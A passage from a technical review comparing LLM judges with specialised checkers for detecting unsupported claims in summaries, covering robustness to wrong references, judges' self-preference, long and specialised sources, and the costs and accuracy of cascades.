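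Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found much larger effects in a related task. They gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer, either an unrelated one of the same type or a plausible one. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the judges lost.

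| Judge | Science questions, unrelated answer | Science questions, plausible answer | General questions, unrelated answer | General questions, plausible answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 33.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 37.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

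Half of the candidates matched the reference, so a judge that rejected every candidate would score 50%. With unrelated answers to science questions, GPT-4o scored 49.8%. The judges most often erred by rejecting a candidate that matched the new reference. Llama 3.3 70B scored 36.2%, so it must also have accepted at least 28% of the candidates that contradicted the reference.

Prior knowledge seems to be the cause. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the wrong answer the judge itself would have given, the loss nearly disappeared. Losses were also smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have memorised.

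Changing GPT-4o's prompt helped only partly. For unrelated answers to science questions, firmer instructions to follow the reference reduced the loss from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2. The reasoning version of Qwen3 did far better than the ordinary one, so training a model to reason seems to help more than prompting it to do so.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't carry over directly to summaries. A one-word reference that makes no sense as an answer is easier to dismiss than an article that develops a false claim at length. Still, GPT-5's small losses suggest that newer judges can largely avoid the problem.

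*Task Matters* (2025) suggests instead that it may get worse, because GPT-5.2 knew the most answers in the paper's tests and its recall suffered most when a passage contradicted them. But this drop in recall shows that GPT-5.2 was not ignoring the passage. GPT-5's results as a judge are more direct evidence.

Training a model to check claims doesn't ensure that it uses the source. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, asked models to label claims about Wikipedia articles as supported or refuted and cite the sentences they used. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, expecting the answer "not enough information". The last column shows how much of its original accuracy each model lost after the deletion, so a higher figure is better.

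| Model | Accuracy with the full source | Share of accuracy lost after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 87.2% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 80.8% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 83.1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training | 96.2% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also trained on sources without the evidence | 95.7% | 99% |

Ordinary training made Llama more accurate but much less dependent on the evidence. The model may have answered from memory, or it may have stopped answering "not enough information" because no claims in the training set had that label. The prompted models also sometimes kept their answers after a sentence was deleted, and some of this is legitimate, since other evidence may remain. After three more rounds of deletion, GPT-4o-mini had lost 78% of its accuracy, while the ordinarily trained Llama had lost only 11%.

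Adding training examples with the evidence removed fixed the problem on this test with almost no loss of accuracy. On climate claims, however, accuracy with the full source was about 10 points lower than after ordinary training. MiniCheck and FactCG are also trained on sources with missing evidence, but Lei and colleagues found that many of their verdicts stay the same when the evidence is removed. Ramprasad and Wallace didn't run their ConflictBank test on specialised checkers, so it doesn't show that those checkers are free of the problem.

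### Whether judges favour their own models

A judge may also favour summaries written by its own model or a related one. A high score for its own work isn't enough to show this, because the work may really be better. *Play Favorites* therefore compared judges with human raters, using a formula that in simplified form is

judge's rating = *a* + *b* × human rating + *γ* (if the judge wrote the response) + *λ* (if a related model wrote it).

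Here *γ* is the judge's preference for its own responses, and *λ* is its preference for responses from its own model family. Suppose *a* is 0, *b* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.25. The judge then gives a response that people rate at 0.5 a score of 0.65 if it wrote the response itself, and 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

The study covered nine models' responses to 596 prompts, 200 of which used news articles from summarisation datasets. For faithfulness, most GPT, Claude and Mistral judges showed little or no self-preference. Mistral Large showed more, while Llama 3 8B rated its own responses well below what the human ratings implied. Most judges showed less self-preference on summaries than on open questions. Across all six qualities rated, GPT and Claude judges also favoured models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

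*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,719 requests about supplied documents, including requests for summaries. Three judges decided whether each response was fully supported, and on average they rated their own models' responses 3.23% higher. The paper describes no correction for real differences in quality, but its published scores allow one, because a third judge from another company can be used to compare each pair of models.

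For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own responses 6.7 points above GPT-4o's, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored Claude's responses only 1.1 points above GPT-4o's. Claude's lead was therefore 5.6 points larger when Claude was the judge. Averaged over both rivals, this extra lead was 4.2 points for Claude, 3.0 for GPT-4o and −1.2 for Gemini, with an overall mean of 2.0. Each score behind these figures is uncertain by up to about 2 points, so Gemini's negative result is not good evidence that it underrated its own responses.

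A bias of 2 to 4 points could reverse the ranking of two summarisers with close scores, but the choice of judge and prompt matters more. GPT-4o accepted about 74% of these three models' responses, while Gemini accepted 89%. The prompt had an even larger effect on a separate labelled set, where GPT-4o wrongly accepted 98% of the unsupported responses with one prompt and 32% with another.

Newer judges still favour their own models in other tasks. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied medical answers and included Claude Opus 5. Every judge favoured its own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges' preferences in several languages with human labels and with the preferences of six unrelated judges, and found that most judges favoured their own model or family. Neither study measured faithfulness, and no published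 study seems to have measured self-preference in faithfulness judging with models from 2026.

Judges can also prefer machine-written text in general. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine small models to choose the better of two summaries of about 100 words, one by a person and one by a language model. The judges rarely chose the human summary, and for most of them the preference for the machine summary was stronger when the two shared fewer words. This held even for summaries by a model with only 1 billion parameters. Fang and colleagues asked about overall quality and had no human ratings for comparison, so some of the preference may have been justified.

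A user who compares summarisers can reduce the risk that a judge favours its own summaries by choosing one from a company that made none of the summarisers. Specialised checkers usually don't write summaries, but GPT-4 wrote much of the training text for MiniCheck, and Llama 3.1 405B wrote much of the training text for its successor. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes the checkers more lenient towards summaries by those models.

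## Long sources and unfamiliar domains

A checker that does well on news articles may do worse on a long court judgment. It may have to read the judgment in pieces, and the subject and style may be unlike anything in its training data.

### Claims that join distant passages

AlignScore and the early MiniCheck models split a long source into pieces and keep the highest score, which works only if a single piece contains all the evidence.

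Suppose a council report states on page 2 that Harlow Ltd won the contract for the Elm Street bridge, and on page 14 that Harlow Ltd filed for bankruptcy in March. A summary says that the firm hired to build the bridge has filed for bankruptcy. With invented probabilities, the scores might be:

| Text that the checker reads | Probability that it supports the claim |
|---|---|
| Piece containing page 2 | 0.15 |
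| Piece containing page 14 | 0.25 |
| Both pages together | 0.95 |

The highest score for a single piece is 0.25, so the checker rejects a supported claim. A more accurate checker would also reject it, because neither piece supports the claim by itself. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would make the checker accept this claim, but also many others that have only half the evidence they need.

Splitting can also cause the opposite mistake. If page 3 reports that the council approved the bridge and page 20 reports that it reversed the decision, the piece containing page 3 fully supports the claim "the council has approved the bridge", and the checker keeps that piece's high score despite page 20.

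Godbole and Jia measured the overall effect by running Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on the same sources twice, first whole and then in 500-token pieces. The table covers only sources longer than 500 words. Its first row is a simple average of the published results for six summary datasets.

| Data | Supported claims accepted, whole → pieces | Unsupported claims rejected, whole → pieces | Balanced accuracy, whole → pieces |
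|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 89.4% → 82.0% | 55.1% → 62.4% | 72.2% → 72.2% |
| Wikipedia sentences (WiCE) | 84.4% → 63.3% | 86.5% → 90.6% | 85.5% → 76.9% |
| Descriptions of businesses | 80.9% → 71.5% | 82.7% → 85.9% | 81.8% → 78.7% |
| Answers to experts' questions | 65.2% → 58.4% | 58.7% → 62.7% | 61.9% → 60.5% |
| Answers to search questions | 86.0% → 84.8% | 85.7% → 85.7% | 85.9% → 85.3% |

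On summaries, splitting had the same effect as raising the threshold. The checker rejected more claims, both supported and unsupported, and balanced accuracy stayed the same.

The extra rejections still matter when estimating an error rate. In one system's summaries of council meetings, people found 14.0% of claims unsupported. The checker rejected 17.2% of all claims when it read whole transcripts and 29.1% when it read pieces. People found errors in 29.8% of the summaries, while the checker flagged 38.5% and 57.7%, respectively.

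On WiCE, splitting lowered the checker's score by 21 points on supported claims and raised it by only 4 on unsupported ones, probably because a Wikipedia sentence often combines details from different parts of the page it cites.

The loss from splitting sources is large enough to change which kind of checker scores higher. On the full WiCE validation data, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored 85.3% when it read whole sources, ahead of GPT-4-turbo at 79.8%, but only 77.3% when it read them in pieces. AlignScore, which always reads pieces, scored 67.3%. Splitting therefore explains at most 8 of the 18 points between AlignScore and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, and the rest must come from other differences between the models.

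Godbole and Jia also suggest a quick way to find the claims at risk. It takes the share of a claim's two-word sequences that occur anywhere in the source and subtracts the highest share that occurs in any one piece. If eight of a claim's ten sequences occur in the source but no piece contains more than five, the difference is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

When the difference was above zero, splitting changed more than 10% of verdicts to "unsupported" on 8 of 11 datasets, while fewer than 5% changed the other way. When the difference was zero, fewer than 10% of verdicts changed on 9 of the 11. The method will miss claims that heavily paraphrase the source, since few of their word sequences occur in it.

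### Stories, judgments and research papers

Most sources in LLM-AggreFact are much shorter than a novel or a judgment. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six checkers on three kinds of longer source:

| Source | Summaries | Average source length | Average summary length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 260 | 6,131 tokens | 12.5 sentences |
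| Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights | 351 | 10,840 tokens | 4.2 sentences |
| Sets of computer science papers | 100 | 14,652 tokens | 43.2 sentences |

The study tested the checkers AlignScore, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, UniEval, both versions of SummaC, and BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the source. It didn't include a prompted LLM judge, so it can't show whether a leading judge would perform better.

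MiniCheck read each source whole. The other five read excerpts, which a program chose separately for each summary sentence:

1. It found the source sentences closest in meaning to the summary sentence.
2. It added the neighbouring sentences on each side to make short excerpts.
3. The checker scored the summary sentence against each excerpt, and the program kept the highest score.

A summary's score was the average of its sentence scores. This method has the same weakness as splitting, because the checker never receives two excerpts together.

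GPT-4o then rewrote every summary in seven ways that were meant to preserve its facts, much as in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests on short documents. These are the average scores for three of the checkers on the legal summaries:

| Version of the summary | AlignScore | MiniCheck | UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Synonyms | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Less varied vocabulary | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
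| Simpler sentences | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shortened | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Paraphrased | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Unrelated source sentence added | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Negations added | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore's ratings by 0.14, enough to take an average legal summary from just above a threshold of 0.5 to well below it. MiniCheck's average rating changed by no more than 0.01 for five of the seven edits.

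Some of this contrast comes from the text given to each checker. When MiniCheck used the same three-sentence excerpts as AlignScore, it averaged 0.53 on the original legal summaries, almost identical to AlignScore's 0.52. Rewording a sentence can also change which excerpts the program selects, so worse excerpts may explain the drop in AlignScore's score.

MiniCheck's scores for individual summaries were also less stable than its average scores. On the science fiction summaries, its average stayed between 0.53 and 0.57 for every edit except negation because increases in some summaries' scores offset decreases in others. MiniCheck was among the three least stable checkers on the stories when measured by the average size of the change in each summary's score.

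### Was the negation test fair?

Many of the negated summaries were probably wrong, so MiniCheck's drop from 0.84 to 0.40 may be less serious than it looks. An entailment model compared each rewritten sentence with the original summary and flagged 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradictions, depending on the type of source. It flagged at most about 5% of the sentences with other edits.

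Mujahid and colleagues argue that a high rate should be expected because the edit was supposed to add negations, and that the summary as a whole may still mean the same. However, their printed example contains plain reversals. The original states that one type of program for simulating fluids learns from observations, and the "equivalent" version states that it does not.

By a rough calculation, real errors could explain the full drop in MiniCheck's scores. The entailment model flagged 56% of the negated legal sentences. If those were all false and MiniCheck gave them 0, while the other 44% kept their original average of 0.84, the new average would be 0.44 × 0.84 = 0.37. The actual average was higher, at 0.40. The same calculation gives 0.18 for the stories and 0.15 for the papers, and the actual averages were again higher, at 0.30 and 0.19.

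On the same assumption, AlignScore did worse than it appears to have done. Its average score rose from 0.18 to 0.20 on the stories and fell from 0.21 to 0.20 on the papers, so the average barely changed even though the negations may have made half the sentences false. Nobody has checked the negated sentences by hand, and MiniCheck did have trouble with negation on short documents, so the question remains open.

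### Wider context and dense claims

Mujahid and colleagues also varied the length of the excerpts. The last row below comes from their main test, in which MiniCheck read the whole source.

| Text read at once | AlignScore: legal | AlignScore: stories | AlignScore: papers | MiniCheck: legal | MiniCheck: stories | MiniCheck: papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
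| Three sentences | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Five sentences | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Whole source | – | – | – | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Longer excerpts raised the scores in most cases, and MiniCheck's scores rose much further with whole sources. The scores of both SummaC versions changed little, as expected of checkers that compare single sentences.

The study had no human labels for faithfulness, so a higher score is not necessarily more accurate. But people wrote these summaries, so most of the sentences are presumably faithful. If they are, a checker that reads a story five sentences at a time and gives an average score of 0.19 is wrongly flagging most of the summary. MiniCheck's score of 0.32 on the papers, even with the whole source, looks poor for the same reason, unless many of those summaries contain material from elsewhere.

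Some claims are hard because they condense a large part of the source. Mujahid and colleagues measured this by comparing a claim *s* with all *n* sentences of the source:

density(*s*) = (1/*n*) × sum over *i* of similarity(*s*, *d*ᵢ),

where *d*ᵢ is a source sentence and the similarity is the cosine between numerical representations of the two sentences' meanings. "The Court found that the procedure lacked safeguards" would score high because it relates to much of the judgment. "Two civilian members of the board were absent" would score low because its evidence is in one place.

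On legal text, all six checkers gave lower scores to denser claims. The decline was steepest for AlignScore and BARTScore and mild for MiniCheck and UniEval. The pattern was the same but weaker on the stories.

On the research papers, many of the checkers gave denser claims higher scores. Mujahid and colleagues suggest this is because several papers in a set often repeat the same point, which gives a general claim many chances to match. When a user splits long documents, rejections are therefore most doubtful for sentences that state an overall finding from a single source.

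### How evenly checkers perform across tasks

An average over many datasets can hide a checker's failure on one of them. Si and colleagues report the standard deviation of each model's macro F1 across 12 datasets. The judges' prompts contained no examples.

| Model | Kind | Average | Spread | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | Checker | 86.4 | 4.6 | 79.0 | 92.4 |
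| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | Judge | 84.4 | 5.1 | 76.8 | 92.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Judge | 86.1 | 5.9 | 72.7 | 93.5 |
| FactCG | Checker | 78.2 | 7.0 | 68.1 | 90.0 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | Checker | 80.7 | 7.5 | 70.0 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ordinary mode | Judge | 76.8 | 7.8 | 65.5 | 91.0 |
| AlignScore | Checker | 75.6 | 12.0 | 45.7 | 92.2 |

AlignScore's spread comes mostly from the CNN summaries, where its default threshold seems to have worked badly. Without that dataset, its spread is 7.7, about the same as MiniCheck's. With a tuned threshold, AlignScore might therefore vary no more than the others.

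Chance also contributes to every figure in the column. Most of the datasets have about 90 claims, so even a checker that was equally accurate on all tasks would show a spread of nearly 4 points, and FaithLens is close to that. A spread calculated from only 12 scores is uncertain by about a fifth, so 4.6 and 5.9 are not clearly different. MiniCheck's 7.5 is less reliable still, because it was calculated from the copied scores that seem to predate the label corrections.

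Both judges and checkers include steady models and uneven ones, so the table doesn't support the idea that judges transfer well and checkers don't. DeepSeek-V3.2 was much steadier with its reasoning mode on. FaithLens also reasons before giving its verdict, but so can ClearCheck, which has a spread of 6.6.

### Claims that take several steps to check

Small checkers are most clearly weak on claims that require several steps of reasoning. Seo and colleagues included two datasets of such claims. HoVer has multi-hop claims about Wikipedia, while CoverBench draws on nine older datasets and includes claims about financial tables and JSON files. A third dataset, SciFact, has scientific claims to check against paper abstracts.

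| Model | CoverBench | HoVer | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, nine examples | 75.1 | 85.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, nine examples | 74.0 | 81.6 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, nine examples | 71.3 | 79.0 | 93.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, nine examples | 68.5 | 78.3 | 92.2 |
| ClearCheck | 66.0 | 81.0 | 87.5 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 59.3 | 74.9 | 89.8 |

MiniCheck is 15.8 points behind o1 on CoverBench and 10.4 behind on HoVer. Each set has more than 230 claims, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The 3.4-point gap on SciFact could be, since that set has only 89 claims. MiniCheck does well on SciFact, where it checks scientific claims against short abstracts, which suggests that technical subject matter is not the cause of its weaker results on the other two sets.

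These scores probably use labels from before the cleaning. Weighted by the number of claims, o1's scores here and its 85.4 on the LLM-AggreFact claims average about 84, but its published overall score is 88.7. The detailed results behind the earlier comparison of prompts show o1 with examples scoring 78.5 on CoverBench, not 75.1. All three models checked have a similar mismatch, so the gaps are more reliable than the exact scores.

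ClearCheck closes about 40% of the gap between MiniCheck and o1 on CoverBench and nearly 60% on HoVer. Its training data included multi-hop claims similar to HoVer's, so HoVer is a weak test of how it handles unfamiliar data. Its gain on CoverBench is better evidence, because the description of its training data doesn't mention tables or JSON. However, ClearCheck still trails all four judges on CoverBench.

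The judges had some help too, because a few of their nine examples came from the same synthetic set.

FaithLens and GPT-5.2 both score 82.9 on HoVer. Like FactCG, FaithLens was trained on claims made from HotpotQA, which is also the source of HoVer's claims. FactCG scores only 73.1, so similar training data is not enough to match GPT-5.2. FaithLens is much larger than FactCG and reasons before giving a verdict, and either difference could explain its higher score.

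### Dialogue

Neither LLM judges nor specialised checkers are consistently better on dialogue summaries. In the validation data used by Godbole and Jia, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had higher balanced accuracy than GPT-4-turbo on interviews (72.1% against 68.5%) but lower on council meetings (77.1% against 81.2%). In later tests by Si and colleagues, FaithLens tied with GPT-5.2 on interviews and beat it on meetings, even though FaithLens's published training sets contain no dialogue summaries.

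Malin and colleagues studied summaries of everyday chats, but their results bear only weakly on the choice between LLM judges and specialised checkers because they included no checker such as AlignScore or MiniCheck. The LLM judge had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings, compared with 0.22 for BERTScore, the best older automatic measure. BERTScore compares the meanings of words in two texts and was not trained to detect unsupported claims.

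The judge also had an easier task than usual, because its best result did not require reading the chat itself. Giving all the points of a summary a single rating, instead of rating each one, cut the correlation from 0.47 to 0.16. Malin and colleagues also trained a model on human ratings from the same dataset to combine the judge with older measures, which raised the best correlation from 0.578 to 0.581. With so few ratings, a gain that small is not evidence that combining the measures helps.

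### Scientific peer review

Checking a review of a scientific paper, like checking a summary, involves comparing it with a long technical source. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to insert errors such as wrong numbers, false attributions and exaggerations into human-written reviews for two machine-learning conferences.

The table shows the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for guessing.

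| System | Kind | Single sentences | Whole reviews | Training on similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-NLI | Checker | 0.07 | 0.03 | No |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Checker | 0.26 | 0.02 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | Judge | 0.56 | 0.21 | No |
| Judge with retrieved excerpts and worked examples | Judge | 0.61 | 0.24 | Only the examples |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Model fine-tuned on such reviews | 0.70 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Qwen3 32B | Model fine-tuned on such reviews | 0.87 | 0.81 | Yes |

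The ready-made checkers were little better than guessing on whole reviews. They read only excerpts picked from the paper by a keyword search, and those excerpts may have left out the evidence. But the judge in the fourth row used the same kind of search and did far better on single sentences, so missing evidence can't fully explain the checkers' poor results. Lin and colleagues did not test AlignScore or any version of MiniCheck.

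On whole reviews, GPT-5.2 instead raised too many false alarms. It caught 89% of the reviews with inserted errors, but its precision was only 55%. About half the reviews had such errors, so it must also have flagged nearly three quarters of the others. Some of those false alarms may have come from opinions, which a paper can neither support nor contradict.

A model with 3 billion parameters beat GPT-5.2 after training on this kind of review. The same procedure had produced the errors in the training and test data, which gave the fine-tuned models a large advantage. They could have learned to recognise the style of the inserted text. When Lin and colleagues had other language models insert the errors to test for this, detection scores changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. Training on one conference and testing on the other also made little difference.

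Real errors are much rarer. Annotators found 20 among 1,161 unaltered reviews. The fine-tuned Qwen3 32B caught all 20 but wrongly flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, which is about 250 false alarms, or more than 12 for every real error. Training on similar data helped the model find the errors, but a person would still have to read about 270 flagged reviews.

### Legal, clinical and non-English summaries

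For legal text, the stress test described above compares specialised checkers only with each other. It shows that AlignScore is fragile when given legal judgments in excerpts, but it does not measure how often any checker is correct on them. Mujahid and colleagues used the released checkers without adapting them, and nothing in the study indicates that the checkers had been trained on judgments.

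ExpertQA is the shared dataset closest to professional writing. GPT-5.2 scored 82.6 on it and FaithLens scored 79.6, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 86 claims. The dataset mixes 32 fields, so neither score shows how a model would do on medicine or law alone.

Mujahid and colleagues used only English texts and warn that their findings may not carry over to medical or financial summaries or to other languages. The dialogue and peer-review studies don't cover those domains or languages either. A hospital summarising patient notes, or a court working in Polish, therefore can't assume that the rankings above will hold for its documents.

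## Cost, combined systems and a test on one's own summaries

A hospital or court in that position has to test checkers on its own summaries, and price is one factor in choosing which ones to test. A leading judge can cost hundreds of times as much per claim as a small checker, although the cheapest judges now cost about as much as small checkers.

### The price gap

Two studies each compared the cost of judges and checkers on the same claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) used about 13,000 claims, and Si and colleagues (December 2025) used about 1,200. The last column shows each cost divided by the cost of that study's own checker.

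| Year | Model | Kind | Cost of the test | Cost per 1,000 claims | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Judge | $165 | $12.69 | 688 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | Judge | $107 | $8.23 | 446 |
| 2024 | GPT-3.5 | Judge | $4.75 | $0.37 | 20 |
| 2024 | MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | Checker | $0.24 | $0.018 | 1 |
| 2024 | AlignScore | Checker | $0.20 | $0.015 | 0.8 |
| 2025 | o1 | Judge | $140.6 | $117 | 1,406 |
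| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Judge | $15.3 | $12.75 | 153 |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | Judge | $1.2 | $1.00 | 12 |
| 2025 | FaithLens | Checker | $0.1 | $0.083 | 1 |

The cost ratio between the leading judge and the new checker fell from about 450 to about 150, mainly because the checker became more expensive. FaithLens has ten times as many parameters as MiniCheck and writes out its reasoning. The later ratio, 153, is very rough because Si and colleagues round FaithLens's cost to the nearest ten cents, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 100 to 300.

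Most of GPT-5.2's cost probably came from the text it generated. The price-tracking site ScriptByAI lists the model at $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports an average of 843 input tokens per claim on a similar mix of claims. That much input costs about $1.50 per thousand claims, which leaves more than $11 for output, or about 800 tokens per claim. One-word verdicts would have brought the total to under $2 per thousand claims.

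Checking 10,000 claims at the 2025 prices costs about $128 with GPT-5.2, $10 with DeepSeek and $0.83 with FaithLens. DeepSeek costs about 12 times as much as FaithLens, but the difference is only about $9, which is less than the cost of the time it takes to install FaithLens.

### What the figures leave out

Both studies priced the checkers by computing time, at $0.80 per hour for a rented graphics processor (GPU). At that rate, MiniCheck's $0.24 covers 18 minutes of GPU time, or about 12 claims per second. The cost would be higher if the GPU were idle part of the time or if the user kept paying for it after the last claim was checked.

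A service that must answer at any hour also pays for the GPU's idle time. Renting one GPU for 30 days costs $576. At 1,000 claims a day, that is $19 per thousand claims, more than GPT-5.2 cost. The GPU becomes cheaper than GPT-5.2 only above about 1,500 claims a day, and cheaper than DeepSeek only above about 19,000. If the results can wait, checking the day's summaries in one nightly batch avoids most of this cost.

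The published figures also exclude the cost of staff to install, update and fix the checker. A judge needs less of that work, but the user has to send documents to another company. Keeping them in one region can cost extra; AWS charges 10% more for single-region calls to OpenAI's model, according to its price list, *GPT-6 Astra*. If the law or a contract forbids sending the documents at all, the user can't use an outside judge, whatever its price.

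### Prices in late 2026

Among OpenAI's models alone, the price of a judge now varies by a factor of about 100. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November at $8 and $40, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Yotta Labs (2026) lists two smaller models from September, GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10 and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50.

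The table shows the cost per thousand claims at these prices, assuming 843 input tokens per claim. One column assumes a ten-token verdict, and the other assumes 800 tokens of written reasoning.

| Judge | Short verdict | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $8.93 | $48.43 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $7.14 | $38.74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $1.79 | $9.69 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.09 | $0.48 |

When Luna gives a short verdict, it costs about as much as FaithLens did on a fully used GPU, so the usual argument that checkers are far cheaper than judges no longer holds for every judge. No published study seems to have tested Luna's accuracy on faithfulness. Its low price makes it worth testing, but small judges have done badly on this task in the past, so it may not be accurate enough to trust.

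Users can also cut the cost of any judge. TrustList gives a 50% discount for GPT-6.2 Astra when users submit claims in a batch and wait for the results. Checking all the sentences of a summary in one call saves even more, because the judge processes the source only once. In *MiniCheck*, this cut GPT-4's cost on dialogue summaries from $16.70 to $6.72. Balanced accuracy barely changed, rising from 71.4% to 72.3% on interviews and falling from 79.9% to 79.7% on meetings.

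Caching also reduces the cost of reading the source when each sentence is checked in a separate call. The provider stores the start of a prompt and charges less when the next prompt begins with the same text, so the source has to come before the sentence being checked. With GPT-6 Astra at the standard rates that AWS lists, reading a 5,000-token source in five separate calls, one for each sentence of a five-sentence summary, costs $0.25. With caching, the first call costs $0.0625 and the other four cost $0.005 each, or about $0.08 in total. Checking the whole summary in a single call costs $0.05 for reading the source.

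### Speed

Speed matters when a reader is waiting for the summary. NVIDIA's *AlignScore Integration*, a guide to adding AlignScore to chatbots, reports an average delay of about 45 milliseconds when the program runs the model directly and 220 milliseconds when it calls the model as a separate web service. Most of the longer delay is therefore overhead from the web service call. AlignScore can also run without a GPU.

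NVIDIA calls this much faster than asking a language model to check the answer, but gives no figure for the language model. The study by do Rosario and Atef did not measure delay either. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, a judge that writes 800 tokens takes roughly eight seconds. A judge that returns one word should take far less time, and it can check sentences in parallel. Readers will notice the wait for a judge that reasons at length, but not AlignScore's delay.

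### Passing doubtful claims to a judge

A cascade uses the judge only where the checker is unsure. The checker scores every claim. Claims above an upper threshold pass, claims below a lower threshold fail, and the judge decides the ones in between. If the checker costs *c* per claim, the judge costs *j*, and a share *s* of the claims goes to the judge, the average cost per claim is

*c* + *s* × *j*.

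Suppose FaithLens checks 10,000 claims and passes 15% of them to GPT-5.2. At the 2025 prices, FaithLens costs $0.83 and the 1,500 calls to GPT-5.2 cost $19.13. The total is about $20, compared with $128 for sending everything to GPT-5.2. Nearly all of it is the judge's share, so a cheaper checker would hardly change the bill. (FaithLens returns a verdict, so the user would first have to compute a score from its token probabilities.)

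The weakness is that claims the checker is confident about never reach the judge. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claims are unsupported and the checker wrongly accepts 300 of them. If it was unsure about only 100 of those 300, the other 200 are still accepted even if the judge is perfect.

AlignScore and the early MiniCheck models, whose scores cluster near 0 and 1, often make confident mistakes. Checkers often accept false sentences that closely copy the source, so a cascade will tend to miss this kind of error consistently.

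### A measured cascade

Do Rosario and Atef tested a cascade on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, 45 from each of its 11 datasets. Jev, TypeSafe's model trained for calibration, checked the claims first, and GPT-6 Astra decided those for which Jev's result was uncertain. Both authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells claim verification.

| Set-up | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Claims sent to Astra | Cost per 1,000 claims |
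|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | None | $0.05 |
| Cascade | 74.1% | 19.2% | 29.9% | $2.92 |
| Astra alone, low effort | 73.8% | 14.1% | All | $8.93 |
| Astra alone, high effort | 74.1% | 13.1% | All | $10.70 |
| Perfect choice of claims to pass on | 82.9% | 12.1% | 20.2% | $1.60 |

The cascade had about the same balanced accuracy as Astra at a third of the cost. Jev alone was also within a point of Astra and cost less than a fiftieth as much as the cascade. The sample is too small to show that any of the three is more accurate than another. For example, the cascade's true balanced accuracy could be about 4 points above or below Astra's.

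The cascade and Astra differ more clearly in the errors they make. The cascade accepted 5.1 percentage points more of the unsupported claims than Astra did (95% interval 1.5 to 9.1). After correction for the number of tests, this difference falls just short of significance, but the corresponding difference between the cascade and high-effort Astra is significant.

Do Rosario and Atef also sent claims to Astra at random, a control that most descriptions of cascades lack. With 31% of claims sent, random selection scored 73.4% and selection by Jev's confidence scored 74.0%. Selection by confidence scored higher at all six shares they tried, by 0.7 to 2.5 points, but chance could explain nearly all of these gaps. Most of the saving came from using Astra less.

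Jev's confidence was a weak guide to which of its verdicts were wrong. Its probabilities separated supported from unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.87, but its confidence separated correct verdicts from mistakes with an AUROC of only 0.72. Of the claims it gave about a 0.05 probability of being supported, people had labelled 29% as supported.

The two models were also both wrong on 66 claims, three times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Wrong labels probably account for some of the 66, because the study used LLM-AggreFact's original labels.

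Nobody seems to have published a working cascade with MiniCheck or AlignScore as the first model. Do Rosario and Atef also ran MiniCheck but dropped it because its scores were so low that they suspected a fault in their own set-up.

### Rechecking only one kind of verdict

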